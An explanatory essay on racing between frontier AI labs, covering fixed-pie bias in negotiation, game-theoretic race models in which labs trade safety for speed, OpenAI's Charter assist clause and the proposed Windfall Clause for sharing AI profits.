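# Competition between AI labs and positive-sum alternatives to racing

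## Do AI labs compete for a fixed pie?

Frontier labs, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are the companies that train the most capable AI models. They compete for customers, researchers and computing power, and to reach each new level of capability first. Their models can also do harm, by accident or through misuse, and finding the dangers takes time and money that a lab could spend on getting ahead. Many researchers worry about a race to the bottom, in which each lab cuts back on safety because its rivals have done so or might. Others think labs can maintain safety standards together while competing for everything else.

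In an ordinary release decision, a lab has a model ready, but its testers ask for two more months. A rival has a comparable model and can ship it next week. The lab has to weigh the risk of permanently losing customers if it waits against the risk of releasing a model it does not understand.

How much a lab gives up by waiting depends on what it and its rival are competing for. A situation is zero-sum, or a fixed pie, when one side's gain is the other's loss. Market share is zero-sum because the shares always add up to 100%. A situation is positive-sum when some outcome leaves every side better off than another outcome would. Safety looks more positive-sum, because a disaster with one lab's model could make the public lose trust in all of them, so every lab benefits if they all avoid one.

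Labs may still fail to reach the better outcome. In a collective action problem, everyone would gain if everyone cooperated, but each party has a reason not to. Such problems can settle into a bad Nash equilibrium, in which no party gains by changing only its own choice. If every lab is rushing, a lab that slows down by itself only falls behind.

Labs might race because they mistake a positive-sum situation for a fixed pie, or they might see the shared danger and cut safety anyway because they benefit from doing so. Better information would help correct the mistake, but it would do little to change the incentive to cut safety.

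### The mistake

Psychologists who study negotiation use the term "fixed-pie bias" for the mistake of assuming that interests are directly opposed when they partly coincide. The classic experiments are in *Social perception in negotiation* (Thompson and Hastie, 1990). *To Err is Human* (Drake, 1995), a dissertation on international negotiation, describes how 180 people bargained as buyers and sellers of a car over financing, delivery date, colour and tax rate, with five possible settlements on each. Financing and delivery were worth more to one side and colour and tax to the other, so a pair could do better if each gave way on what it cared less about than if they split every issue down the middle.

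Thompson and Hastie asked the players to estimate the other side's payoffs at the start, after five minutes and at the end. A player with the bias assumes that the other side's payoffs mirror their own. For example, a seller who could earn from nothing to $4,000 on financing assumes that the buyer's payoffs run from $4,000 down to nothing, in the same steps. Most players, or nearly all according to Drake, came in expecting fully opposed interests. They did most of their learning about the other side's payoffs within the first few minutes, and players who learned early earned more than those who learned late.

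People also miss interests that coincide completely. *The Mythical Fixed Pie* (Bazerman, 2003) describes a simulation in which Leigh Thompson had pairs negotiate eight issues, on two of which both sides wanted the same thing. Even so, 39% of pairs failed to settle on the shared preference for at least one of the two. Negotiators who did settle on it often believed they had beaten the other side. *Lose-lose agreements in interdependent decision making* (Thompson and Hrebec, 1996) reviews 32 experiments that document agreements in which both sides missed a shared preference.

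People assume a fixed pie partly because they lack information. Negotiators who don't know what the other side wants tend to assume it has the same priorities as they do (Pietroni et al., 2008). Negotiators can miss shared interests even without hostility. In *Mind or Message?* (2026), 160 pairs of AI agents bargained and reached agreement 96.2% of the time, but 76.6% of their deals missed the issue on which both sides wanted the same level.

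Suspicion of a rival can still lead people to see its proposals as one-sided. Bazerman recounts a 1990 study in which Lee Ross and Connie Stillinger asked people to judge an arms-reduction proposal. Of those told that it came from the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, 56% thought it strongly favoured the Soviet Union, while 27% of those told that it came from President Reagan thought it favoured the Soviet Union. An AI lab might read a rival's proposal for joint safety rules with the same suspicion.

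Nobody appears to have measured fixed-pie bias inside an AI lab, and the experiments give mixed guidance on what a measurement would find. *Multiparty Negotiations and the Fixed Pie Perception* (Montgomery, 2020) reports a study in which bargaining among several parties broke the fixed-pie assumption and made negotiators more cooperative. That may apply to AI, since there are more than two frontier labs. But in the experiments of *They saw a negotiation*, neutral observers spotted compatible interests more often than the negotiators did, and high involvement made partisan observers less accurate. Lab executives are highly involved in the competition, so they may miss compatible interests too.

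### The trap

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) argues that labs might race even if they see their situation clearly. All three worked at OpenAI, so they knew the business from inside and their employer had a stake in the answer. They reason from the economics of product safety and don't measure how labs behave.

Askell and colleagues start from the premise that companies usually have good reasons to sell safe products. A carmaker that sells cars with bad brakes loses customers, pays damages and faces regulatory action. Drug companies, like AI labs, gain from reaching the market early, but there is no obvious race to the bottom on drug safety. They think the most plausible explanation is that market forces, liability and regulation already make companies in established industries bear much of the cost of their failures.

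Market pressure, liability law and regulation are all weaker checks on safety in AI than in other industries. Buyers cannot easily judge how safe a complex model is, so they cannot pay less for a risky one. The company may not know either, because neural networks are hard to interpret. Much of the harm also falls on people who bought nothing. For example, a biased tool for pre-trial risk assessment hurts the accused, not the court that bought it. Courts have trouble attributing diffuse harms, such as a general loss of trust in online sources, to any one company. A disaster could cost more than a company or its insurer could pay, and the company has little financial reason to consider losses it could not cover. Regulators need a detailed understanding of the technology, and companies can move abroad to avoid regulation.

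Askell and colleagues wrote when there was little AI-specific regulation, and that part of their argument is now dated. But *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) raises the same worry. It accepts that there may be some profit in safe AI if the market or the fear of regulation demands it, but warns that fierce competition may distort the calculation.

Competition adds to the effect of these weak incentives. If one lab cuts back on testing to go faster, its expected place in the race improves and everyone else's gets worse, which gives the others a reason to cut back too. (Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman had already modeled this formally.) If they all cut back, they end up in roughly the order they started in, with riskier systems.

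Askell and colleagues define cooperation fairly modestly. A lab cooperates if it maintains an acceptable level of investment in safety and defects if it does not, but it can still compete as hard as it likes on research. This distinction matters because the public often benefits when rivals fail to cooperate. A price war, for example, is also a collective action problem for the companies involved, and antitrust law exists partly to stop them from solving it by agreeing on prices.

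### A worked example

Two labs each choose whether to be careful or cut safety. A lab scores 3 if both are careful, 0 if only it is careful, 4 if only it cuts safety, and 1 if both do. If a lab thinks its rival will be careful with probability *p*, its expected score is 3*p* if it is careful and 4*p* + (1 − *p*) = 3*p* + 1 if it cuts safety.

Cutting scores one point more than not cutting whatever *p* is, so both labs cut and each scores 1. Neither has misjudged its options, and neither can do better by changing course alone, but each would have scored 3 if neither had cut. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

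Now suppose that liability or inspection lowers the reward for cutting alone from 4 to 2. Care is still worth 3*p*, but cutting is now worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*) = *p* + 1, so care is the better choice whenever *p* is above one half. Mutual care is now a Nash equilibrium, since a lab that cut alone would drop from 3 to 2. Mutual cutting is still one too, since a lab that turned careful alone would drop from 1 to 0. Which equilibrium the labs reach depends on what each expects the other to do.

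Askell and colleagues identify five factors that make cooperation more likely, and each corresponds to a number in the example. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), a summary for general readers, adds suggestions and cases from other industries.

| Factor | In the example | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | Raise *p* | Labs disclose what they spend on safety and commit publicly to a standard |
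| Shared upside | Raise the 3 (both careful) | Early safety norms prevent failures and misuse |
| Low exposure | Raise the 0 (only this lab careful) | Entry rules: electronics makers had to drop lead solder to sell in the EU, so a rival's refusal cost them little |
| Low advantage | Lower the 4 (only this lab cuts) | Common standards: a maker of odd USB connectors gains nothing, because they fit few devices |
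| Shared downside | Lower the 1 (both cut) | Evidence that failures hurt everyone: after the Three Mile Island accident, the nuclear industry set up its own safety inspectorate |

The factors do not work equally well alone. Trust alone makes no difference in the original game, because a lab that is 99% sure its rival will be careful still gains a point by cutting corners. If greater fear of disaster lowers the score for mutual cutting from 1 to −1, but the score for cutting against a careful rival stays at 4, being careful is the better choice only when *p* is below one half. A lab then has reason to be careful only if it expects its rival not to be. Askell and colleagues note that games of this type are an exception, in which more trust weakens the incentive to cooperate.

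Some experimental evidence supports the role of expectations. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analysed the choices of 338 people who played a simplified AI race in pairs. A safe move took a player forward one step. An unsafe move took the player forward one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate payoff, but raised the chance of a setback if the player won or tied. The experimenters set the maximum risk at 10%, 60% or 90%. Contrary to their preregistered predictions, unsafe play did not differ significantly between the two higher risk levels, and players' general appetite for risk did not predict it. The best predictor was whether the opponent had just played unsafe. Falling behind also tended to encourage unsafe play, though this result was less robust. These patterns come from exploratory analysis of a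 game, so they are suggestive at best about companies, but they are what one would expect if people cut safety largely because they think the other side will.

Cooperation between real labs is in some ways harder than in the example, because safety comes in degrees, a lab may underinvest in it without meaning to, and outsiders may be unable to tell whether the lab is keeping its word. But labs also interact repeatedly, so they can build trust and retaliate against cheats, which makes a one-off game too pessimistic a guide. Askell and colleagues add that very rapid progress would reduce this advantage by making the real contest more like a single round.

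### What the labs could do

Askell and colleagues propose four strategies, of which only the first, promoting accurate beliefs, directly addresses the mistake of assuming a fixed pie. They want to correct the idea that labs can safely ignore the risks, the habit of counting relative gains instead of absolute ones, and the belief that labs' interests conflict more than they do.

They also suggest joint research on resources and methods everyone could use, such as benchmarks, safety datasets and ways of formally verifying what a system can do. The third strategy is openness. Labs could explain their release decisions, admit outside visitors or pay outsiders to find flaws. They can open up in small reciprocal steps, so that no single step exposes them to much risk. The last strategy is to reward high standards and punish low ones, through praise and criticism, money, law, or privileges such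 as early access to the newest computing hardware.

In the original game, only changing the payoffs can make care worthwhile, so incentives matter most. If labs are already in the modified game and only suspect each other, openness and accurate beliefs might be enough. Which game the labs are in is an empirical question that the 2019 analysis cannot settle.

### Is there a race at all?

All of this assumes that being first brings a large advantage. The first company to market may keep its methods secret, hire scarce researchers early and win customers who find it costly to switch. But latecomers can copy the leader's research, learn from its customers and wait until the regulations are clearer, and some economists argue that these advantages often outweigh those of being first. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that if first-mover advantage in AI is weak, labs have less reason to trade safety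 for speed, and they present their analysis as a study of the more pessimistic cases.

They reply that a moderate advantage is enough and that a race needs no finishing line, since labs that are close together have a reason to hurry as long as staying ahead benefits them. Still, this is a large concession, and a recent model suggests that it could matter a great deal. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), removing the contest for the prize closes more than 90% of the gap in the probability of catastrophe between racing labs and coordinated ones. That figure depends on the assumed prize and racing speed. It also depends on the order in which the changes are made, because removing the contest closes less of the gap if labs already take into account the whole shared hazard instead of only their own part of it.

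A different objection is that talk of a race may help to create one. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) argue that the race narrative alone, like an actual race, could encourage people to cut corners on safety and governance or make conflict more likely. More recent critics make a similar complaint about the supposed race between the United States and China. Verity Harding, DeepMind's first global head of policy, calls that framing "a self-fulfilling prophecy", Computer Weekly reports. Companies have also invoked the race when asking for new energy infrastructure, the removal of state regulation and access to copyrighted data, according to The Wire China.

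Askell and colleagues also warn against needlessly adversarial rhetoric, and add that treating companies as pure profit-seekers, as their own analysis often does, can be self-fulfilling too. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh acknowledge that the rhetoric reflects real shifts in strategy, including competition for a limited pool of researchers. In the original game of the worked example, such rhetoric changes nothing, because cutting safety is the better choice whatever rivals do. It could do damage in the modified game, where a lab that keeps hearing that its rivals will stop at nothing may lower its estimate of *p* below one half, and then it will cut safety too.

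## How does a race lead labs to cut safety?

The scores in the worked example above were assumed. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models labs that race for one large prize and can move faster by cutting safety. It began as a report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, and a journal version followed in 2016. Many later models of AI races extend this model or change one of its assumptions.

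### The model

Suppose *n* labs are racing to build the first extremely powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and a maximum, µ. Each chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a lab down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the lab with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

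A lab gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 0 if any lab causes a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the lab gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the lab doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

The maximum capability, µ, reflects how much ability counts compared with recklessness. Dropping every precaution adds at most 1 to a lab's score. That makes little difference if capabilities range from 0 to 20, but it almost entirely determines the outcome if they range from 0 to 0.1.

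Suppose two labs know each other's capabilities, 1.0 and 0.8, and enmity is 1. If both are fully safe, the stronger lab wins and the weaker one gets nothing. But the weaker lab can overtake by cutting its safety to just under 0.8, which gives it almost an 80% chance of the prize. The leader has to cut its own safety in response, and the two labs keep taking turns to cut until the leader's safety is down to 0.2. The weaker lab could then draw level only by abandoning safety altogether, which would make disaster certain if it won, so the leader wins with an 80% chance of disaster.

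The general rule follows from the same reasoning. Call the leader's margin Δ. If the leader's safety is *s*, the runner-up can draw level only at a safety of *s* − Δ, so winning is worth *s* − Δ to it. Staying behind is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The runner-up is indifferent when

*s* − Δ = (1 − *e*)*s*, which gives *s* = Δ/*e*.

If the margin is larger than *e*, the leader can be fully safe. Below that, safety falls as the race gets closer, reaching zero in a tie.

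Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for labs that know only their own capability (private information) and for labs that don't know even that (no information). They thought the no-information case resembled AI research in 2013, when groups knew their resources but not how hard the problem was. A lab with no information has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If it cuts its safety by a tiny ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth *se*. But it also runs an extra risk of ε in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway. The expected gain and the added risk balance when *se*/µ = 1/*n*.

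| What labs know | Winner's safety (at most 1) | Average disaster risk |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | µ/(*en*) | 1 − µ/(*en*), or 0 once µ reaches *en* |
| Own capability, *x* | *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1) | 1 − µ*n*/((*n* + 1)(*en* − *e* + 1)), for µ up to *en* − *e* + 1 |
| Everyone's capability | Δ/*e* | 1 − µ/(*e*(*n* + 1)), plus (µ − *e*)ⁿ⁺¹/(*e*(*n* + 1)µⁿ) once µ exceeds *e* |

With µ = 1.5, the formulas give these risks:

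| Labs | Enmity | No information | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 5 | 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |

The race here is more dangerous with more labs and safer with less enmity between them. Surprisingly, it is also safer when labs don't know where they stand, because a lab that can't tell whether cutting safety would change the result cuts it less.

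It is less clear whether labs should also keep their capabilities secret from each other. When capabilities are private, only weak labs take big risks, so the danger is high only if every lab is weak. When capabilities are public, a close race between the top labs is enough. In the two-lab example, secrecy is slightly safer at an enmity of 1, and openness is safer at 0.5. But even at 0.5, openness is safer only while µ is below about 1.67. At µ = 2, the risk is 19% with private information and 23% with public information.

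### Losing by racing

Both labs lose by racing, even at an enmity of 1, where only winning counts. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) gives each lab's expected payoff before anyone knows which is more capable. For two labs that will later learn each other's capabilities, that payoff is half the average safety level, or about 0.24. It would be 0.5 if both labs were fully safe. The more capable lab wins either way, so cutting safety only destroys about half the prize's expected value.

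The situation is therefore positive-sum, and fully informed, rational labs still race.

An agreement would be easiest to reach before the labs know their ranks. Once they do, at an enmity of 1, only the leader gains from safety, because the runner-up gets nothing whether they race or not. At an enmity of 0.5, both gain. With capabilities of 1.0 and 0.8, for example, moving from racing to full safety would raise the leader's expected payoff from 0.4 to 1 and the runner-up's from 0.2 to 0.5. But the runner-up would still have a reason to break the agreement, because cutting its safety to just under 0.8 would raise its expected payoff from 0.5 to almost 0.8.

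Fixed-pie bias would make this worse by inflating *e*. If the true enmity is 0.5 but both labs act as if it were 1, the leader in the example halves its safety from 0.4 to 0.2, and the average risk under public information rises from 30% to 52%. With no information, the risk rises from 0% to 25%, all of it due to the mistake. Correcting the mistake would lower the risk a lot in either case, but a 30% risk would remain under public information.

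Enmity, *e*, compares a rival's success with a disaster, so a lab can overestimate it by exaggerating how bad a rival's victory would be or by underestimating how bad a disaster would be. For example, if a lab values winning at 1, a rival's safe success at −1 and a disaster at −9, its enmity on the model's scale is only 0.2, and the public risk at µ = 1.5 falls to about 13%. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes a related argument that the gains from racing may be smaller than its supporters believe, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race.

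### Does the disaster cancel out?

Armstrong and colleagues assume that a disaster hits every lab equally. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes a similar assumption and concludes that fear of being beaten determines whether a player moves first. The loss from a catastrophe appears in every player's payoff, so it cancels out when a player compares moving first with moving second.

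The cancellation depends on someone building the dangerous system regardless. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, adds the possibility that nobody builds it. If one side pauses, the other can also pause and get 0, or it can build and get a prize *W*, with a risk *p* of a disaster and a loss of *D* instead. Pausing is better when *p* is above *W*/(*W* + *D*), which is 10% if the disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good. Above that threshold, the game works like the modified version of the worked example, which game theorists call a stag hunt. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) likewise argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium. It gives the loser of a safe race 1 minus a "winner's advantage", which is much like enmity.

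In these more hopeful models, a lab chooses whether to race, and racing carries a fixed level of risk. In the 2013 model, a lab can always cut safety a little more to get past a rival, which makes restraint much harder to sustain. Real labs probably face both kinds of choice. The decision whether to train a much more powerful model looks like the first kind, and the decision about how many weeks to test it looks like the second.

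### Luck

In the 2013 model, the highest score always wins, so even a tiny lead decides the race. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck. Two states compete to build a dangerous military technology, and a higher score only improves a state's chances of winning. A parameter called decisiveness sets how much it improves them. When decisiveness is close to zero, the race is nearly a coin toss and neither state gives up safety to win. As decisiveness grows without limit, the results approach those of the 2013 model.

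Public information then leads rivals who are far apart to compete less, and rivals who are close to cut safety drastically. Emery-Xu and colleagues plot the risk at an enmity of 0.9 and µ = 1.44, near the values used above. In their plot, openness is more dangerous than secrecy when decisiveness is above about 6, and safer below that. So the warning about information applies mainly to races in which progress is predictable and a small lead is likely to settle the outcome. Not knowing one's own capability remains at least as safe as knowing it privately.

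Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. Soviet leaders exaggerated their arsenal, hoping that the United States would give up. Instead the Americans, believing they were behind but unable to see by how much, built as fast as they could. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Sputnik illustrates the opposite lesson, that openness can also start a race. Everyone could see the launch, and the space race began because the Americans learned they were close behind. Emery-Xu and colleagues picked these cases to fit their model, so the cases illustrate its logic but don't test it.

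Another change to the 2013 model lets the loser's technology cause a disaster, not only the winner's. Each side then gets less of the benefit of its own caution and invests less in it, so the risk goes up. This version seems closer to the present situation, in which several labs run powerful models at once.

### More than one move

The pressure to cut safety also depends on how far away the prize is. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira et al., 2019) models a race with many rounds, each of which brings some income, and a large prize at the end. Unsafe developers move faster and save the cost of precautions, but they risk a setback that wipes out their gains, and they may lose a round's income if an inspector catches them. In a long race, the income from each round matters more than the distant prize, and safe behaviour tends to spread because labs that avoid setbacks keep earning.

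In a short race where unsafe labs move 1.5 times as fast as safe ones, the racers as a group do better by being safe once the risk of a setback exceeds 1 − 1/1.5, or 33%. But labs that copy the most successful strategy choose safety only when the risk exceeds 78%. Regulation helps between these two thresholds, in what Han and colleagues call the dilemma zone. Below 33%, they argue, forcing labs to be safe would make the racers worse off, though harm to people outside the race could still justify it.

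People may not respond to risk this neatly. In the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, each of the three risk levels would fall in a different zone, yet players still often chose the unsafe move at the highest risk level.

The 2013 model also has all labs choose their safety once, at the same time, whereas real labs can react to each other. At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) discuss that exchange and ask why such an agreement is so hard to reach.

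In one model, two firms advance a technology until they stop for good, and each advance risks a disaster that ends both firms' profits. If each firm sees at once when the other stops, the race goes no further than the level of technology at which a firm would want to stop if its rival had. Either firm can stop at that level, knowing that the other will see it and follow. If detection is too slow, racing until disaster strikes also becomes an equilibrium. Trust matters too, because a firm that suspects its rival would never stop has little reason to stop first. Faster detection can backfire when trust is moderate, because a firm then loses less by waiting for the other to stop.

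In a second model, from Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), firms can slow down and speed up again. Safety research advances at a steady pace, and danger arises only when the leading firm gets ahead of it. If the danger is low, firms race. If it is high enough, always racing is no longer an equilibrium, but keeping pace with safety research is. In between, both are equilibria. In one numerical example from this middle range, a leader faces a rival that never slows down. The leader's payoff is 0.3448 if it races and 0.3396 if it slows until the rival catches up, so a rational leader keeps racing even though the difference is only about 1.5%.

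In that middle range, both firms can stay slow because each expects that cheating would start a race. Secrecy weakens this deterrent, because if firms hide new models for a long time before deploying them, a firm that cheats can build a large lead before its rival responds. The firms then stop holding back.

This reverses the 2013 result about information. In a one-shot race, a lab that learns how close its rival is can only use that to decide how much safety to give up. In a continuing race, it can also see whether the rival is slowing down, and slow down only if the rival does. Labs that want to reduce the danger would therefore do better to reveal their conduct than their capabilities, though it is hard to reveal one without revealing something about the other.

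### How many labs, and who slows first

Later models differ on whether more competitors raise the risk. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Splitting the same resources among more firms shifts them towards speed and raises the risk. Past a certain number, firms keep racing even though they expect reaching the goal to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains, in an account by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), that a firm would suffer from a rival's catastrophe anyway, so it may as well try to win. But in an earlier model by Polborn (2025), adding competitors beyond the first two reduces recklessness. In the 2013 model, extra labs can raise or lower the risk under private information. They lower it when µ is high, because they make a weak, reckless lab less likely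 to win.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* uses illustrative numbers to show how speed raises the risk of catastrophe. Three racing labs get through the most dangerous period of development in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a common rule governed how much computing power went to research, they would take 69 months, giving safety research time to catch up, and the chance would fall to 4.1%. If the labs kept racing but each had to devote a quarter of its computing power to safety, up from 5%, the chance would fall only to 53.6%. The starting figures come from a scenario, so comparing the policies is more informative than any single percentage.

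In the same model, all labs would slow to the coordinated pace if they published their research findings immediately. Nobody could then get ahead, and each lab's research would add to the danger of every lab's models, including its own. Learning that a rival is close, without seeing its findings, encourages a lab to speed up instead. In practice, labs would publish late and withhold some findings.

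Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if one firm credibly commits to a slower, safer course, its rivals should slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, rivals only partly match the slowdown, and one lab's restraint achieves far less than the same limit applied to every lab.

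## Can labs promise in advance to help a rival or share the prize?

In the 2013 race model, labs cut safety because losing to a rival is bad for them, and enmity (*e*) measures how bad. A promise made before the race gets close could make losing less bad. OpenAI has promised to help a rival under certain conditions, and researchers at Oxford have proposed a contract under which the winner would give away part of its profits.

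### OpenAI's promise to assist a rival

OpenAI first published its Charter, a short statement of principles, in April 2018, according to the software developer Simon Willison (2026). The Charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It expresses OpenAI's concern that the last stage of AGI development could become a race that leaves no time for adequate precautions. OpenAI therefore commits "to stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI first. It would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

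In the race model, this assist clause could make a big difference. In the earlier example, with capabilities of 1.0 and 0.8 and an enmity of 0.5, both labs gain if the runner-up stops, because the leader can then be fully safe. But the runner-up would gain even more by promising to stop and then overtaking the leader once it had chosen full safety, so the leader will make that choice only if it believes the promise.

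The clause would improve safety less in a race with more labs, because it binds only OpenAI. Suppose a third lab has a capability of 0.7. When the second lab stops, the leader's margin grows only from 0.2 to 0.3, and its safety rises from 0.4 to 0.6. The second lab's help might widen the margin further if it made the leader faster.

The Charter doesn't specify who would judge whether a rival is value-aligned or close to AGI. Presumably OpenAI would, and it would have a lot to lose by saying yes. Its directors might be as suspicious of a competitor's values as people were of the Soviet proposal in the arms-reduction experiment. A rival could also exaggerate its progress to make OpenAI stop, much as Soviet leaders exaggerated their missile arsenal.

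The clause might also never apply in very close races, where the model predicts the most danger. It applies to a project that comes close to AGI before OpenAI does, and in such a race OpenAI could reasonably think that its own chances were as good as anyone's.

OpenAI's structure gives some protection against a self-serving decision. Its nonprofit controls the for-profit company, and on safety and security issues the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. That would help if the directors treated assisting a rival as a safety issue. But according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical campaign site, nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, so they would be deciding whether to give up the lead of a company they help run.

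### Is the promise still in force?

*Our principles* (Altman, 2026), which OpenAI published on 26 April 2026, lists five principles: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. The assist clause is not among them. Instead, Altman expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further.

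This is weaker than the Charter in some ways, because it is an expectation rather than a commitment, gives no example of what would trigger it, and would not require OpenAI to stop competing. But it might be easier to act on, because labs could collaborate on an unsolved problem without agreeing on who was ahead, and OpenAI would not have to vouch for a competitor's values first.

Euronews reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safer project (Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*), but on 24 June 2026 the Charter page still included that commitment. Three weeks earlier, OpenAI (2026) had said in its public policy agenda that the five new principles guided its work. *Our principles* doesn't mention the Charter, so it is unclear which text would take precedence if the two conflicted.

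OpenAI may not be free to drop the Charter. In October 2025 it turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose alongside profit. The attorneys general of California and Delaware set conditions for not objecting. Under the agreement with the California Attorney General (2025), the new company will publish the Charter as the principles it will use to carry out its mission. The agreement ends only if both sides consent in writing. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists a similar condition.

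Critics of the restructuring welcomed this. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) treats it as a renewed commitment to stop and assist, and quotes a lawyer in the Delaware attorney general's office who called the Charter "one of the key concessions that we got". But the critics think the clause would legally bind the company only if it were in the certificate of incorporation, and it isn't. An earlier letter from Not For Private Gain pointed out that the operating agreement of OpenAI's previous for-profit company had put the Charter's principles ahead of any obligation to make a profit.

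California also gets 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to certain changes, such as to the company's mission, but this requirement doesn't cover edits to the Charter. OpenAI could apparently rewrite the assist clause without warning, though the attorneys general might then argue that it had broken the agreement. Labs do revise such promises, as Anthropic did with its commitment to pause. So a rival would be unwise to slow down on the assumption that OpenAI would honour the clause.

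OpenAI's leaders have since talked more about labs cooperating while they continue to compete. In September 2026, Altman said the industry needed to put egos and competition aside to deal with safety risks, and hinted at a pact (Oreskovic (2026), in *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*). OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, from November, proposes shared safety standards but also credits competition with driving progress and helping prevent concentration of power. That is an argument against the assist clause itself, because there would be fewer independent labs if two leading ones merged their efforts. Shared standards are closer to what Askell and colleagues meant by cooperation.

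### The Windfall Clause

A lab could instead keep racing but promise to share what it wins. In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) propose a contract that would oblige an AI firm to donate part of its profits if they became extremely large compared with the world economy. Their main concern was fairness, because AI might put many people out of work while making a few companies' shareholders enormously rich. The donations could compensate those who lost out.

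They suggest the following rates as an illustration, not a final proposal:

| Annual pre-tax profit, as a share of gross world product | Share of the profit in this bracket that the firm donates |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

As with income tax, each rate applies only to the profit within its bracket. A firm with profits of 2% of world product would owe nothing on the first 0.1%, 1% on the next 0.9% and 20% on the last 1%. Its total would be 0.209% of world product, or about a tenth of its profits. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a firm that makes $5 trillion in profit in 2060, when they expect world product to be $268 trillion. It would donate about $488 billion.

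When they wrote, only the oil company Saudi Aramco earned enough to reach the second bracket. Apple's profits in 2018 were about 0.06% of world product. If world product were $100 trillion, payments would begin at annual profits of $100 billion, and a firm that earned $150 billion would owe $500 million, or a third of 1% of its profits. The 20% rate would begin at $1 trillion. Anthropic is a long way from paying anything. It had an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to a filing cited by Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*

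O'Keefe and colleagues give several reasons why a firm might sign. It could win goodwill from customers and attract researchers who want to work for a responsible company. They cite a study in which firms with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid wages 38% lower than firms with a poor one. Governments might also be less inclined to overtax or seize a company that had promised to share its gains, and nationalizing it would anger the other countries that expected to benefit.

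The promise also has a low expected cost when the firm makes it, because a windfall is unlikely. O'Keefe and colleagues rely on this when they argue that American company law allows directors to make it. But the argument weakens as a windfall becomes more likely, so a lab that waits until it is about to win may find the pledge much harder to justify to its shareholders.

A firm that had signed might try to evade the payments. It could move profits into a subsidiary, so O'Keefe and colleagues propose calculating what it owes from the accounts of the whole group and extending the contract to its affiliates. It could also reduce its profits through unnecessary spending, but because the rates are marginal, a firm always keeps more by earning more and never faces a sudden jump in what it owes. These answers deal with the crudest kinds of evasion, but a firm that owed hundreds of billions of dollars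 would still have a strong reason to look for others.

Firms that sign could also lose ground to firms that don't. The design limits this risk by requiring very little of a firm until it is enormous. The 1% rate is close to what a typical Fortune 500 company gives to charity, and the 20% rate is slightly below the average corporate tax rate. Once a signatory is enormous, though, it would have noticeably less to reinvest than an equally profitable rival that had not signed.

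### How sharing the prize could slow a race

Bova and colleagues add the Windfall Clause to the 2013 model and show that it could also make a race safer. In their version, the winner donates a share τ of the prize to good causes. The variable *d* measures how bad a lab considers giving this money away instead of keeping it, from 0 (no loss) to 1 (as bad as disaster).

A safe win is then worth 1 − τ*d* to the winner. The loser's payoff is lower by *e*(1 − τ), because it minds only the part of the prize that the winner keeps. As a fraction of what winning is worth, that gap is the effective enmity:

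*e*′ = *e*(1 − τ)/(1 − τ*d*).

The labs behave as they would in the original race, but with *e*′ in place of *e*. If the leader's margin is Δ, its safety is Δ/*e*′, up to 1. Donating makes the prize smaller but also narrows the gap between winning and losing, so the labs have less reason to cut safety.

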